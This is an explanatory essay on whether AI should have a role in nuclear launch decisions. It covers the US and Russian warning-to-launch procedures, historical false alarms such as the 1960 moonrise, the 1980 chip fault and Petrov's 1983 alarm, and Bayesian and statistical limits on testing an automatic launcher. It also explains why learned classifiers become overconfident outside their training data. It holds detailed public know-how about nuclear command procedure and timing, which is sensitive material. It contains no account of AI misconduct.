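# AI and nuclear launch decisions: the case against delegation and the case for automatic retaliation

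## How a decision to launch nuclear weapons is made

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the system of people, sensors, procedures and communications that a state uses to detect an attack, decide whether to use nuclear weapons and send the order. Nine states have nuclear weapons, and as far as public evidence shows, people make the launch decision in all of them. Specialists have argued for about a decade over what role artificial intelligence should have in this system, particularly whether a machine should ever be able to order a launch.

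Most of them say it should not, because they think AI is unreliable and vulnerable to deception. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025), a retired US Air Force lieutenant general, called today's language models "too brittle, skewed, and opaque" even for analysing the intelligence behind a nuclear decision. Opponents also argue that an enemy has a strong incentive to feed such a system false signals or corrupt the data it learns from.

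The opposing argument, for automatic retaliation, is older than modern AI. A state that expects an enemy's first attack to kill its leaders has a reason to make retaliation possible without them. The Soviet Union partly acted on this reasoning when it built a back-up launch system called Perimeter, and the American analysts Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin want something similar for the United States. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) discuss both in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* and add a non-defensive use, in which a state might automate its launch decision to make its threats more believable. In the half hour a launch decision may span, sceptics mostly worry about whether the warning is true, while advocates worry about whether anyone will be alive to respond.

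### From warning to launch

*The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019) describes the American procedure minute by minute for a case in which Russia fires land-based missiles and the president decides to fire back before they arrive. Blair had been a missile launch officer.

| Minutes after Russian launch | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | Infrared satellites detect the heat of the rocket engines |
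| 4 | Warning teams report no, medium or high confidence in an attack |
| 4–9 | At medium or high confidence, officers notify the president and call in advisers |
| 9–10 | The head of Strategic Command briefs the president on the threat and the options |
| 10–15 | Ground radars detect the missiles in mid-flight |
| 10–17 | The president deliberates |
| 17–17.5 | The president names an option; the Pentagon checks the president's identity |
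| 18–20 | The Pentagon formats and transmits the order |
| 20–22 | Crews authenticate the order, set targets and unlock the missiles |
| 22–27 | American land-based missiles leave their silos |
| 27–30 | Russian warheads begin to explode on American territory |
| 35–40 | American submarines begin to fire, one missile every 15 seconds each |

The table assumes a flight time of about 30 minutes. Missiles from submarines close to the American coast need only 15, according to the Arms Control Association's *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*. That is too short for a procedure that takes 22 minutes to get the first missile out of its silo.

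The satellites send their data to several command posts at once, including NORAD, the joint American and Canadian warning organisation in Colorado, and Strategic Command in Nebraska, which runs the nuclear forces. Radar must confirm the satellite warning under a rule called dual phenomenology, which requires two kinds of sensor that work on different physical principles to report an attack. A reflection that fools a satellite's infrared camera, for example, should not affect a radar. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) lists five main radar sites, in Greenland, Britain, Alaska, California and Massachusetts, with a range of about 3,000 miles.

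The rule governs how officers assess a warning, but it does not bind the president, who, as Knight-Boyle points out, may order a launch before the radars have reported. Harvey (2019), a former senior Pentagon official for nuclear programmes, writes in *U.S. Nuclear Command and Control for the 21st Century* that radars would detect an attack 10 to 20 minutes after launch. At the late end of that range, the radars would report when, by Blair's schedule, the president must already have decided.

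Meanwhile, more people have been joining a telephone conference. Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command, told Knight-Boyle about a "graduated set of activities" in which officers first check the warning against other intelligence and then bring in steadily more senior people. In a massive surprise attack, they would bring in the president at once. Some advisers may not join the call in time, and Blair adds that those who do will only listen unless the president asks for their views. Once the president wants to discuss strikes, the call becomes a formal decision conference.

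The launch options are in the "black book", which a military aide carries near the president in a briefcase known as the football. Planners simplified the book after Jimmy Carter complained that it was too dense to use quickly, and a later aide compared it to a breakfast menu. The president can choose an option from the book, ask for a new plan, or wait for the attack to land. In a crisis, a new plan is feasible only for a small number of weapons, because lawyers still review it.

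To give the order, the president reads out a code from a plastic card, which proves only the president's identity. The Pentagon's command centre then sends an encrypted message of about 150 characters containing the chosen plan, the launch time and the codes that unlock the missiles. Crews compare the message's authentication codes with codes from their own safes. In the land-based force, five crews of two officers share control of 50 missiles, and the "votes" of two crews are enough to fire them. These missiles can leave about two minutes after the order arrives and submarine missiles after about 15 minutes, and nobody can recall either once launched. Crews can confirm that an order is authentic, but from a bunker they have almost no way to judge whether it is lawful or wise, so any such check has to happen higher up.

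Knight-Boyle reports the usual expert estimate that the president would have under ten minutes to decide. Blair's schedule allows seven minutes after the first briefing. Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, estimates two or three minutes at best, after subtracting from the thirty minutes the time needed to establish that an attack is real and to get the missiles away. Much of the difference probably depends on when the count starts. A president who begins to weigh the options at minute 10 has seven minutes on Blair's figures, while one who waits for the radar report at minute 15 has two.

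### Why the hurry, and whom it concerns

The procedure exists to permit launch on warning, which means launching after sensors report an attack but before any warhead lands. American officials also use the term "launch under attack". The idea dates to at least 1968, when a Strategic Air Command history described launch on warning as the best military response to Soviet submarine missiles aimed at American silos (National Security Archive, 2019). Launch on warning became part of American war plans under Carter and Reagan.

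The ten-minute window reflects fear of a first strike, a nuclear attack that aims to destroy the other side's weapons or leadership before the other side can use them. Missile silos are vulnerable because they do not move and an enemy knows where they are. But a second strike, which is retaliation with whatever forces survive, does not depend on silos. Harvey observes that a growing share of American warheads is at sea, where a surprise attack cannot easily reach them, and that each land-based missile is a less attractive target now that it carries one warhead instead of three or ten. A president can therefore wait until after an attack and still hit the most important targets. The Institute for Defense Analyses makes the same point more cautiously, saying that a president can always wait for more information, though in some circumstances waiting may leave the country worse off. The ten-minute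 window is therefore a deadline only for saving the land-based missiles, though arguments for faster machines often confuse it with a deadline for any retaliation.

The hard case is decapitation, an attack that kills or cuts off the leaders who could order retaliation. Harvey writes that the scenario that most strained the American system in the Cold War was a low-flying cruise missile fired at Washington, with little or no warning, from a quiet submarine near the east coast, and that "we never adequately solved this problem." Blair expected such missiles to escape detection for their entire flight, in which case the sequence in the table would never start. The United States keeps airborne command posts that can take over from the Pentagon and Strategic Command and can launch the land-based missiles directly, but they still need an order from the president or a lawful successor.

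*Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems* (Ryabikhin, 2019) describes three ways in which Russia's system differs. First, authority is less concentrated. The president, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff each have a briefcase terminal, and permission to fire requires a code from at least two of them. Second, warning is more automatic. Software raises the threat level by itself, while the operator reports over a separate channel and can argue that the message is an error. The designers had planned a visual channel for human evaluation but later removed it because they reasoned that experts write and test the algorithm without time pressure, whereas an operator has less training and may be upset. Third, Russia has a backup system, Perimeter, for sending launch orders if the normal route is lost.

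### Three kinds of software

People use "AI" for quite different things here, and the objections do not hit all of them equally.

A rule-based system follows if/then statements written by programmers. For example, a rule might raise an alert if a heat source climbs faster than a set speed and its track ends in North America. Engineers can read the rules and test them one at a time, but the system can fail in situations the programmers didn't foresee. Ryabikhin, writing about Russian warning software, concludes that no one can foresee every problem caused by natural events, unskilled operators or deliberate provocation and write it into algorithms.

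A learned classifier gets its rule from examples. Engineers train it on many recorded launches and many things that are not launches, until it sorts them correctly. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes software of this type that Northrop Grumman was developing for the US Space Force in 2024, which uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to assess whether it is a missile. Nobody wrote the resulting rule down, so nobody can fully inspect it, and its accuracy depends on how closely the event resembles the training examples.

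A language model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, also learns from data, but it produces text. It can summarise reports, compare options or recommend one. Its open-ended output makes it more useful to an adviser but much harder to test, since it can state falsehoods fluently.

An enemy can try to fool any of the three systems with decoys, but poisoned training data threatens only the systems that learn. Experiments in which language models play national leaders in a simulated crisis provide evidence about those models but very little about a radar classifier. The case for automatic retaliation does not depend on machine learning, because blast and seismic sensors wired to fixed rules could trigger the launch. Engineers could have built such a system decades ago.

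### Four places for a machine

**Reading sensors** has been automated longer than any other step. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), the record of a workshop with 30 specialists, reports that the United States already uses rule-based systems to merge warning data from several command centres and is probably exploring systems based on machine learning. Machine learning has since come into use in missile warning. In September 2025 the Space Force accepted for operations a new stage of FORGE, the ground system that processes missile-warning data. *Space Force operationally accepts SciTec Forge missile warning ground system* (Oxford, 2025) quotes the system's maker as saying that it has "AI/ML throughout the stack" and detects fainter threats sooner. In the same month, Shanahan stated that there is no evidence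 that any nuclear state intends to put AI directly into nuclear command. His statement is consistent with the maker's only if processing warning data is not part of nuclear command, but the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) counts missile-warning satellites and their ground systems among the elements of nuclear command.

The Defense Innovation Unit's *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine* is a Pentagon call for software that would merge radar, satellite, video and intelligence data on missile threats and display results within five seconds, preferably two. Bids are due in September 2026. The alerts would include confidence scores and be for use by human analysts or "automated workflows". Military Times' *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (2026) links the project to missile defence in wars like those in Ukraine and Iran, so nuclear warning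 may not be its main purpose.

Specialists disagree about using AI to advise the president. In a January 2025 debate covered by Breaking Defense's *ChatNC3*, the former Pentagon official Sarah Mineiro argued that faster pattern recognition would give the president more time. Paul Scharre, who led the group that wrote the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, replied that nobody has training data for a nuclear war. Blair's schedule suggests another limit to Mineiro's argument. Software might save most of the roughly three minutes of analysis between satellite detection and the first confidence report, but it cannot bring a missile into a radar's view any sooner, and it does little about the minutes that officers spend finding the president. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists workshop also worried that quick machine assessments would push leaders to decide faster and so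 use up the time saved. They noted that changes of doctrine could give leaders more time without AI.

It is harder to establish which advisory AI is in use. General Anthony Cotton, as head of Strategic Command, said the command would use AI "to enable and accelerate human decision-making". Scharre and Michael Depp told War on the Rocks (2026) that nuclear uses are "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to planning, intelligence analysis and office work. It is unclear from the public record whether language models have any role inside nuclear command. Shanahan thinks they may matter anyway, because agencies are trying them out elsewhere and a machine-written assessment can reach nuclear planners without being labeled as one. The table also leaves out an earlier stage, predicting a launch before it happens. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine*, a 2026 investigation of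 contracts and commanders' statements, found AI entering systems that attempt this. A wrong prediction could prompt an attack on missiles that were not going to be launched.

No state is publicly known to let a machine decide whether to launch nuclear weapons, and neither Mineiro nor Scharre wanted one to. Congress has made it American policy that AI must not weaken the requirement of "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's order. A machine given this decision could do one of two jobs. It could launch on warning, judging from satellite and radar data whether an attack is real. Or it could act as a dead hand, a system that waits for evidence that nuclear weapons have exploded and then orders retaliation without the national leaders. Doubts about early warning are a strong objection to a machine that launches on warning but a weaker one to a dead hand, which can fail in other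 ways.

**Transmitting.** American orders still begin as spoken words from the president and pass through officers to the crews, over equipment so old that parts of it used floppy disks until 2019. Much of it could not run modern AI, though the Congressional Budget Office expects the Pentagon to spend $154 billion maintaining and modernising the system from 2025 through 2034. The only current use of AI that Scharre and Depp mention is in cybersecurity, to protect the networks. Russia has gone further with ordinary automation. Ryabikhin describes a new generation of its command system that can send orders directly to missile launchers, apparently with no officer handling them on the way. A machine that only relays orders cannot misjudge an attack, but it can pass on a forged or mistaken order that a person might have queried. People do not always query such orders either. Blair knew of an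 exercise in which Strategic Command relayed a practice launch order as a real one.

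## False alarms and the arithmetic of rare events

Since 1960, when the United States opened its first radar station for detecting long-range missiles, warning systems have produced false alarms of nuclear attack. Five are well known. Whether a machine with the authority to launch would have done so in each case usually depends on which signal would have triggered it.

### The Moon over Greenland

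Ray's *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, an official Air Force history of the radar network, gives the plainest account of the first case. On 5 October 1960, days after the station at Thule in Greenland began operating, the rising Moon set off level five at NORAD, then the highest alarm level. The station swept the sky with two fan-shaped beams, at 3.5 and 7 degrees above the horizon. A missile would cross both quickly, and the computer would then predict where it would land. The Moon's echo took 20 minutes to pass from the lower beam to the upper one. The computer predicted no impact, so NORAD's staff treated the alarm as false.

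A radar calculates distance from the delay between a pulse and its echo. Thule's search radars had an estimated range of 2,500 nautical miles, but the Moon is about 240,000 miles away, so its echo took 2.6 seconds to return, and by then the radar had sent more pulses. Time's *Reaching for the Moon* explains that the echo looked on the screens just like one from a much nearer missile. In 1957 the Air Force had required a system that would reject false alarms from meteors and atmospheric effects, but apparently nobody had thought of the Moon. Engineers soon blocked its echoes, but then test equipment, vehicles near the antennas, and later satellites and their fragments also set off alarms, and each needed its own fix.

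Popular versions are more dramatic. Time describes a "frantic flap" across the continent, with bombers waiting on the runways. Wright (2015), in *The Moon and Nuclear War*, repeats the claim that the warning came with 99.9 percent certainty, but notes that accounts of the reaction range from calm checking to near panic. Ray's history mentions neither the figure nor any panic. An official historian has reasons to make the staff look calm, but the station's users also had good grounds for doubting it, because it was still under test and the Air Force did not declare it fit even for manual operation until 31 December.

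The Moon would have set off a launcher triggered by alarm level five, but not one that waited for a predicted impact. There were no warning satellites yet to check the radar against.

### A test attack and a faulty chip

On 9 November 1979, a simulated Soviet attack from a test of NORAD's computers appeared on the live warning display and from there on screens at Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon. *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979) contains the explanation that Defense Secretary Harold Brown wrote for President Carter. The display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, but the satellites and radars were working normally and had detected none. Officers at both sites noticed such anomalies within 60 seconds. A Threat Assessment Conference, the emergency call one level below the one that brings in the president, dismissed the attack in under six minutes. No nuclear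 forces went on higher alert, although NORAD launched ten fighters and the president's airborne command post took off without him.

Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong training tape. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls this a distortion, because test software had reached the live display in a way that NORAD could not later reproduce. It also quotes the most famous account, by the former defence secretary Robert Gates. In that account, William Odom, a White House military aide, wakes the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, with a call at three in the morning to report 250 missiles, then calls again to report 2,200. Brzezinski is a minute from phoning Carter when a third call cancels the alarm.

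Historians have since questioned this account, and it is hard to reconcile with Brown's memo, in which officers doubted the warning almost at once. According to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022), Odom did get a night call that autumn, but it came on 3 October, when a radar indicated a missile launch off Oregon. Gates may have merged the two incidents.

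The alarms of 1980 came from the equipment that sent NORAD's findings to other command posts. To check that the lines worked, NORAD continuously sent a message formatted like an attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. A Senate investigation, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), found that a faulty chip had randomly replaced some of the zeros with 2s. NORAD's own screens got their data by another route and showed no attack, and its staff could not see what their equipment was sending out.

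The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), another memo from Brown to Carter, describes what the other command posts saw on 3 June. Strategic Air Command's display showed two missiles and then, within seconds, 200. In less than two minutes its bomber crews were heading to their aircraft to start the engines. After six minutes the display showed 2,020 land-based missiles. Later the Pentagon's display showed 200 submarine missiles and then 220 land-based ones, all of which had supposedly landed already.

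Officers gave Hart and Goldwater three reasons for disbelieving the warnings: the sensors showed nothing, the numbers followed no pattern that a real attack would produce, and different command posts were getting different numbers. Even so, the alert lasted more than half an hour. A command aircraft in the Pacific took off, as the conference procedure required, after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat. Three days later NORAD ran the same equipment in the same configuration to find the fault. The false warnings returned, and Strategic Air Command sent its crews to start their engines again.

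The 46-cent chip is probably the right explanation but may not be a complete one. Stray 2s do not account for the 9,000 missiles displayed for a few seconds at a back-up command post on 28 May, or the six displayed at the Pentagon on 6 June. Brown also told Carter that NORAD could not make the suspect circuit fail again in tests.

In both years the false data entered the system downstream of the sensors. Barrett points out in *False Alarms, True Dangers?*, a RAND analysis of how a war might start by mistake, that dual phenomenology does not protect against such faults. An automatic launch system connected to NORAD's processed warnings would have received reports of a massive attack on 9 November and again in June, while one connected directly to the satellites and radars would have received none.

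Direct connection also has problems. Hart and Goldwater list two Threat Assessment Conferences from the same period that started with a sensor. In the first, a radar in Oregon had picked up an old rocket body falling out of orbit. The second came in March 1980, when the Soviet Union fired four submarine missiles in a training exercise and the early track of one seemed consistent with a target in the United States.

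Senators Hart and Goldwater wrote that "in no way" was the United States near nuclear war in June 1980. GAO, the audit office of Congress, testified in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions." The records support the senators' view that a launch was not close, since nobody convened the conference that would have included the president. But the officers rejected the warning so quickly because they could compare it with a second set of displays, fed directly by some of the sensors.

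### Petrov and the Norwegian rocket

The two alarms in Moscow are less well documented, and many of the familiar details come from participants' later recollections. On 26 September 1983 a Soviet warning satellite picked up reflected sunlight, and the computer reported the launch of an American missile, followed by four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the satellite centre, told his superiors it was a false alarm. He later said he had reached this conclusion because nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles, he did not trust the new system, and ground radars had detected nothing.

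Petrov had no authority to launch anything, so the common description of him as the man who saved the world overstates his part. His job was to assess the warning, and the leaders above him would still have had to decide what to do, probably with radar reports available. He kept a false warning from going up the chain with his endorsement at a very tense time. An automatic launcher would have fired if it relied on the satellites alone, but not if it also required a radar report, because there were no missiles for radar to detect.

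On 25 January 1995 Russian radar correctly detected a rocket, but it resembled a missile launched from a submarine. Norwegian and American scientists had launched it to study the northern lights. Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the notice had not reached the radar crews. The warning reached President Boris Yeltsin, whose nuclear briefcase was switched on for what he said was the first time. Within minutes the track showed that the rocket was not heading for Russia. There is no good public evidence for the claim, made in some retellings, that Yeltsin was about to order a launch.

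According to Barrett, one rocket got so much attention because Russian officers apparently feared that a single warhead, exploding high above the country, could disable its electronics ahead of a larger attack. This makes Petrov's reasoning hard to turn into a rule. A launcher programmed to ignore small numbers of missiles would have been safe in both 1983 and 1995, but it would also have ignored the single warhead those officers feared.

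### What an alarm is worth

The people who dismissed these alarms relied partly on sensor data and partly on a belief that an attack was unlikely. Bayes' rule gives the weight that such a belief should have. It takes the probability of an attack before the alarm, known as the prior, and turns it into a probability after the alarm:

P(attack given alarm) = P(alarm given attack) × P(attack) ÷ P(alarm)

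Suppose, purely for illustration, that the chance of an attack is 1 in 1,000 a year, that the warning system detects 99% of attacks, and that each day without an attack carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of a false alarm, or about one false alarm every 27 years. Over a million such years, the system would detect 990 of 1,000 attacks and give about 36,500 false alarms. Only about 2.6% of its alarms (990 of 37,490) would therefore signal a real attack.

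Now suppose there is a crisis and the chance of an attack is 1% a day. In a million such days there would be 10,000 attacks, 9,900 of them detected, and only 99 false alarms. An alarm would be right about 99% of the time.

The table gives the probability that an alarm is right for these two cases and one in between, with lower and higher false-alarm rates. The detection rate is 99% throughout.

| Chance of attack | False alarm on 1 day in 100 | 1 day in 10,000 | 1 day in 1,000,000 |
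|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 a year | 0.03% | 2.6% | 73% |
| 1 in 10,000 a day (about 3.6% a year) | 1% | 50% | 99% |
| 1% a day | 50% | 99% | 99.99% |

The sensors, the software and the alarm stay the same down the middle column. Only the estimate of the enemy's intentions changes, which radar cannot measure. A person who receives the warning can use a current estimate to judge it. An automatic launcher needs the estimate in advance, either as a fixed threshold or as a crisis setting that somebody switches on, so the launch decision still includes political judgement, but someone has made that judgement earlier and with less information.

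Leaders can also badly misjudge the chance of an attack. Barrett discusses Able Archer, a NATO exercise in November 1983 that Soviet leaders for a time took as cover for a nuclear strike, while NATO saw no crisis. Leaders who apply Bayes' rule correctly but put the chance of an attack at 1% a day, when it is really 1 in 1,000 a year, will conclude that an alarm is 99% likely to be true when the correct figure is 2.6%.

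The 99% figure for a crisis also assumes that false alarms stay as rare as in peacetime, which is doubtful. In Barrett's model, officers normally have time to rule out weak indications of an attack, but in a crisis the deadline for a launch decision may arrive first, so these indications can also cause false alarms. If this raised the chance of a false alarm to 1 in 100 a day, only half of all alarms would be real.

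The false-alarm rate in the example is lower than the early American rate. In *Questions From Your NMCC Visit*, Brzezinski (1978) told Carter that there had been seven false alarms since 1960, roughly one every two and a half years. At that rate, about one in 400 alarms in the peacetime example would be real. NORAD's commander had reported no confidence in any of the seven, so none got past human assessment.

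The number of false alarms depends on what counts as an alarm. By Hart and Goldwater's figures, American command posts held 3,703 routine conferences between January 1979 and June 1980, and another 147 about detections that might threaten North America. Four incidents led to a Threat Assessment Conference, and none led to the conference that includes the president. An automatic launcher set to act early in this sequence would fire often, while one set to act late would depend on filtering that people now do.

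People can also use details that a bare alarm leaves out, as Petrov did. Suppose, for illustration, that one real first strike in 100 would begin with only five missiles, but half of all false alarms would look like that. Seeing five missiles would then divide the odds of a real attack by 50. In the crisis example, the odds would fall from 100:1 in favour of a real attack to 2:1. Programmers could build this reasoning into software, but they would have to guess how an enemy would attack, and the enemy might learn what they had guessed.

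Frequent false alarms can also make people stop believing true ones. Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues (1975), in *The Evolution of U.S. Strategic Command and Control and Warning, 1945-1972*, describe a 1958 test of the Arctic radars that watched for Soviet bombers. One type of radar gave about 9,750 alarms, of which operators judged 14% genuine. Another gave up to four false alarms a minute, and its operators lost confidence in it. In June 1980, Defense Secretary Harold Brown told President Carter he was determined that repeated false alarms should not cause a real one to be ignored.

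Even a 99% chance that an attack is real may not be enough to justify launching. A state that launched on such alarms would start a nuclear war by mistake one time in 100. A state with missile submarines at sea can usually wait instead and still be able to retaliate.

### Why testing cannot settle the matter

Engineers could test an automatic launcher by connecting it to live sensors but not to any missiles. If it had NORAD's early false-alarm rate, the test would probably reveal within a few years that it was unreliable. Showing that a launcher is reliable enough takes far longer.

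Suppose the launcher has an unknown probability p of a false launch in each trial. The chance of completing n independent trials without a false launch is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value that makes this chance 5%, so (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. When p is small, the bound is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 300 trials without a false launch, for example, we can say with 95% confidence only that the probability of a false launch is below about 1 in 100 per trial.

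The same reasoning applies to years of operation. To show with 95% confidence that a system produces fewer than one false launch in 1,000 years, engineers would need about 3,000 system-years without a failure, or about 4,700 with a single failure. A launcher that had run perfectly from 1960 until now would have shown only that its rate was below about one false launch in 22 years. Even one in 1,000 years is a fairly lenient standard. If all nine nuclear states had systems that just met it, the world could expect a false launch about every 111 years.

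Running 3,000 copies for one year would shorten testing and help to find random hardware faults. But it would add very little evidence about events that happen once in a generation, because all the copies would receive the same sensor data, including the same moonrise on the same night. Simulated attacks and false alarms can add variety, but only of the kinds people think to simulate.

Engineers in other fields get round this problem by measuring how often each component fails and calculating the rate for the whole system. If two independent sensors each gave a false alarm on one day in 10,000, both would give one on the same day only once in 100 million days. This is the best argument that a launcher could be made safe enough, and it is the logic behind dual phenomenology. But it holds only if the failures are independent. If just one false alarm in 100 came from something that affected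 both channels, such as a fault in the computer that combines them, the joint rate would be about one day in a million, a hundred times the rate for independent sensors.

The failures of 1979 and 1980 were of this shared kind. GAO judged them preventable in *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), and NORAD took steps to prevent them, including a separate $16 million test centre. GAO also concluded that false launch indications from sensors could recur, because "no system can be built to cover all exceptions." The system then had 84 computers and more than 10 million software instructions. Any substantial change to such a system weakens the evidence from its earlier years, because the version that ran without failure is no longer in use.

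### Would better AI change the answer?

The false-alarm rate has been taken as given so far, but supporters of AI in early warning expect to improve it. Agahi suggests that software could compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of earlier missiles and look for odd patterns in sensor readings that point to faulty equipment. If a system's ability to tell missiles from other things stays the same, making it more sensitive catches more attacks but also produces more false alarms. A better classifier could reduce both missed attacks and false alarms.

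The table suggests that making false alarms 100 times rarer would raise the probability that a peacetime alarm was right from 2.6% to 73%. Raising the detection rate from 99% to 100% would leave the 2.6% almost unchanged. It would still matter a great deal in a real attack, and leaders who trusted the system not to miss one might be more willing to wait.

AI could also save time by clearing up false alarms sooner. The alert of 3 June 1980 lasted longer than a Soviet land-based missile would have taken to arrive, but most of the delay came from procedure, since the sensor data had shown from the start that something was wrong with the warning.

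How much AI would have helped varies among the five incidents. A program that compared outgoing warnings with sensor data would have caught the errors of 1979 and 1980 without machine learning. NORAD added ordinary software to check its messages, and Strategic Air Command told its duty officer to compare NORAD's warnings with direct sensor data, under most conditions, before alerting the crews. A modern classifier might well have distinguished sunlight from a rocket engine in 1983. It might also have rejected the Moon as a threat, although its training data would not have included a moonrise. In 1995 it could have correctly identified the object as a rocket, but the Russians already knew that. They needed to know why someone had launched it, and Agahi accepts that AI may lack the political and military context to answer that.

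A further difficulty with using better warning to justify automatic launch is that better warning also makes human launch decisions safer. The expected number of mistaken launches is the number of false alarms multiplied by the chance that a false alarm leads to a launch, which is 100% for an automatic system. With one false alarm in a million days, such a system would launch by mistake about once in 2,700 years on average, and it would take some 8,200 years without a false alarm to confirm that rate. If the same software instead alerted a person who rejected nine out of ten false alarms, mistaken launches would be one-tenth as frequent. Keeping a person in the decision therefore remains safer even as warning improves, as long as that person does not simply accept whatever the machine reports.

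The human record is also too short to prove much. Brzezinski's seven alarms, the four Threat Assessment Conferences and the two cases in Moscow add up to about a dozen serious alarms, and none of them led to a launch. By the same statistics, that record is consistent with a chance of more than one in five that the next such alarm would lead to a launch.

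## Why learned models fail outside their training data

People who hope AI will make false alarms rarer are relying largely on learned classifiers. These work well only when new events resemble their training examples, and nobody has an example of a large nuclear attack.

### How a classifier learns a boundary

Suppose engineers want software that tells missile launches from other sources of heat, such as fires and reflected sunlight. They collect recorded events, label each one as a launch or not, and describe it in numbers such as brightness, speed and duration. A formula combines these numbers into a score. The formula is arbitrary at first, and training repeatedly adjusts it to reduce the mismatch between scores and labels. The finished formula defines a boundary through the space of possible events, and anything on one side of it counts as a launch.

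Many boundaries would separate the same examples about equally well. They agree near the examples, where a mistake would have raised the error count during training, but they may disagree elsewhere.

Engineers measure a classifier's accuracy by testing it on events kept out of training. If it gets 100 out of 100,000 wrong, they can say with 95% confidence that its error rate on such events is between about 0.08% and 0.12%. This holds for a network with billions of parameters as well as for a simple formula, but only if future events come from the same source as the test events and in the same proportions.

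Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it receives in use. It can happen when a new kind of object appears or when the proportions change. If half the training examples are attacks but real attacks almost never happen, the model's estimates of the probability of attack will be far too high, because by Bayes' rule that probability depends on how common attacks are. The meaning of an observation can also change. A missile regiment that leaves its base in peacetime is probably on exercise, but in a crisis it may be preparing for war.

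### Confident and wrong

A classifier usually reports a confidence along with its answer. It is calibrated if about 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are right, and overconfident if fewer are.

Take an invented classifier that uses only brightness, on an arbitrary scale. Nearly all the fires and reflections in its training data have a brightness close to 2 and nearly all the launches are close to 8, but one event in 1,000 is at the wrong end. A standard formula that fits these data is:

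P(launch) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s)), where s = 2.3 × (brightness − 5)

| Brightness | Score s | Stated probability of a launch |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (typical fire) | −6.9 | 0.1% |
| 5 (the boundary) | 0 | 50% |
| 8 (typical launch) | 6.9 | 99.9% |
| 12 (nothing like it in training) | 16.1 | 99.99999% |

In tests on 100,000 similar events, this classifier is 99.9% accurate and almost perfectly calibrated. Then sunlight strikes high clouds at an unusual angle and produces a brightness of 12. The classifier reports a launch and puts the chance of a mistake at one in 10 million. It is more confident about this reflection than about a typical real launch because the score measures distance from the boundary, and the reflection is far onto the launch side. The score doesn't depend on how far the reflection is from any training example. Deep networks have much more complicated boundaries, but their confidence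 can also grow with distance from the boundary.

The problem would barely show in the usual statistics. If 20 such reflections appeared among the 100,000 ordinary events, the classifier would get all 20 wrong, but its overall accuracy would fall only from 99.9% to 99.88%. A common calibration score, which averages the gap between confidence and accuracy over all events, would fall from 1 to 0.9998.

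Engineers can add a second program that measures how far an event is from the training data and flags anything unfamiliar. This is worth doing and would catch the reflection. But the first real attack would probably look unfamiliar too, so the flag cannot distinguish a new kind of false alarm from a new kind of attack. Operators would learn only that the classifier's confidence is unreliable in this case. If there are no operators, the designers have to choose in advance whether an unfamiliar event leads to a launch.

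### What warning software can learn from

Plenty of data exists for telling whether something is a rocket. *On Integrating Artificial Intelligence With Nuclear Control* (Rautenbach, 2022) notes that launches of older ballistic missiles are extensively recorded, but that newer models with fewer tests may require simulated data. Some newer weapons also behave differently, such as gliders that manoeuvre in the upper atmosphere instead of following the predictable arc of an ordinary warhead.

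There is much less data on whether a rocket is part of an attack. Recorded launches are mostly tests and space flights, typically one or a few at a time and often announced in advance. A first strike might involve hundreds of missiles from silos and submarines, while the attacker jams sensors and tries to deceive them. No large nuclear attack has happened, so every example of one in a training set has to come from an exercise or a simulation.

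Messmer (2025), in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, adds that peacetime data differ from crisis data. In a crisis both sides move forces, change their communications and fly more patrols, so a model trained on peacetime data would detect many anomalies at once. Software trained on other kinds of crisis might also misinterpret the signals, because a nuclear crisis depends heavily on the history and habits of the states involved. Messmer still thinks AI in early warning could reduce the danger if it gave leaders more time.

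Saltini, who studies AI and nuclear weapons, turned these worries into a story set during a war over Taiwan in 2029. An American warning system trained on synthetic data has detected every test launch. One day it falsely reports a barrage of missiles from Chinese submarines, and the United States fires back because there is no time for further checks. Some people later blame an odd combination of a submarine drill and unusual weather. The story portrays distribution shift fairly, but it leaves out the radars, which should have detected no missiles. For the mistake to get through, the same model would have to interpret the radar data too, or leaders would have to act before that data arrived.

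A dead hand has to recognise explosions rather than missiles, and there is more data on explosions because states have carried out about 2,000 nuclear tests. But none of those tests took place while a country's cities and communications were being destroyed, which is the situation the system would have to identify.

### VRYAN

In the late 1970s, long before modern machine learning, the Soviet intelligence service, the KGB, built a computer model to calculate the risk of an attack on the Soviet Union. It was called VRYAN, from the Russian for "surprise nuclear missile attack". According to reports that later reached American intelligence, the model contained about 40,000 weighted items of military, political and economic data and expressed Soviet power as a percentage of American power. KGB experts considered the Soviet Union safe at 60 percent and dangerously inferior below 40 percent. By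 1984 the figure had reportedly fallen to 45 percent.

The KGB's computer model, VRYAN, seems to have been right about the trend. *A Cold War Conundrum* (Fischer, 1997), a CIA historical study, describes a KGB computer estimate from early 1981 which concluded that the Soviet Union was in effect losing the Cold War. The inference from Soviet decline to an American attack was weaker. The KGB's analysts assumed that a United States with decisive superiority might strike first, and they reportedly chose their data from factors they thought had decided the Second World War. They had no case of one nuclear power attacking another at any ratio, including those below 40. VRYAN was not a learned model, since experts set its weights by hand, but a learned model would have had the same gap in its data.

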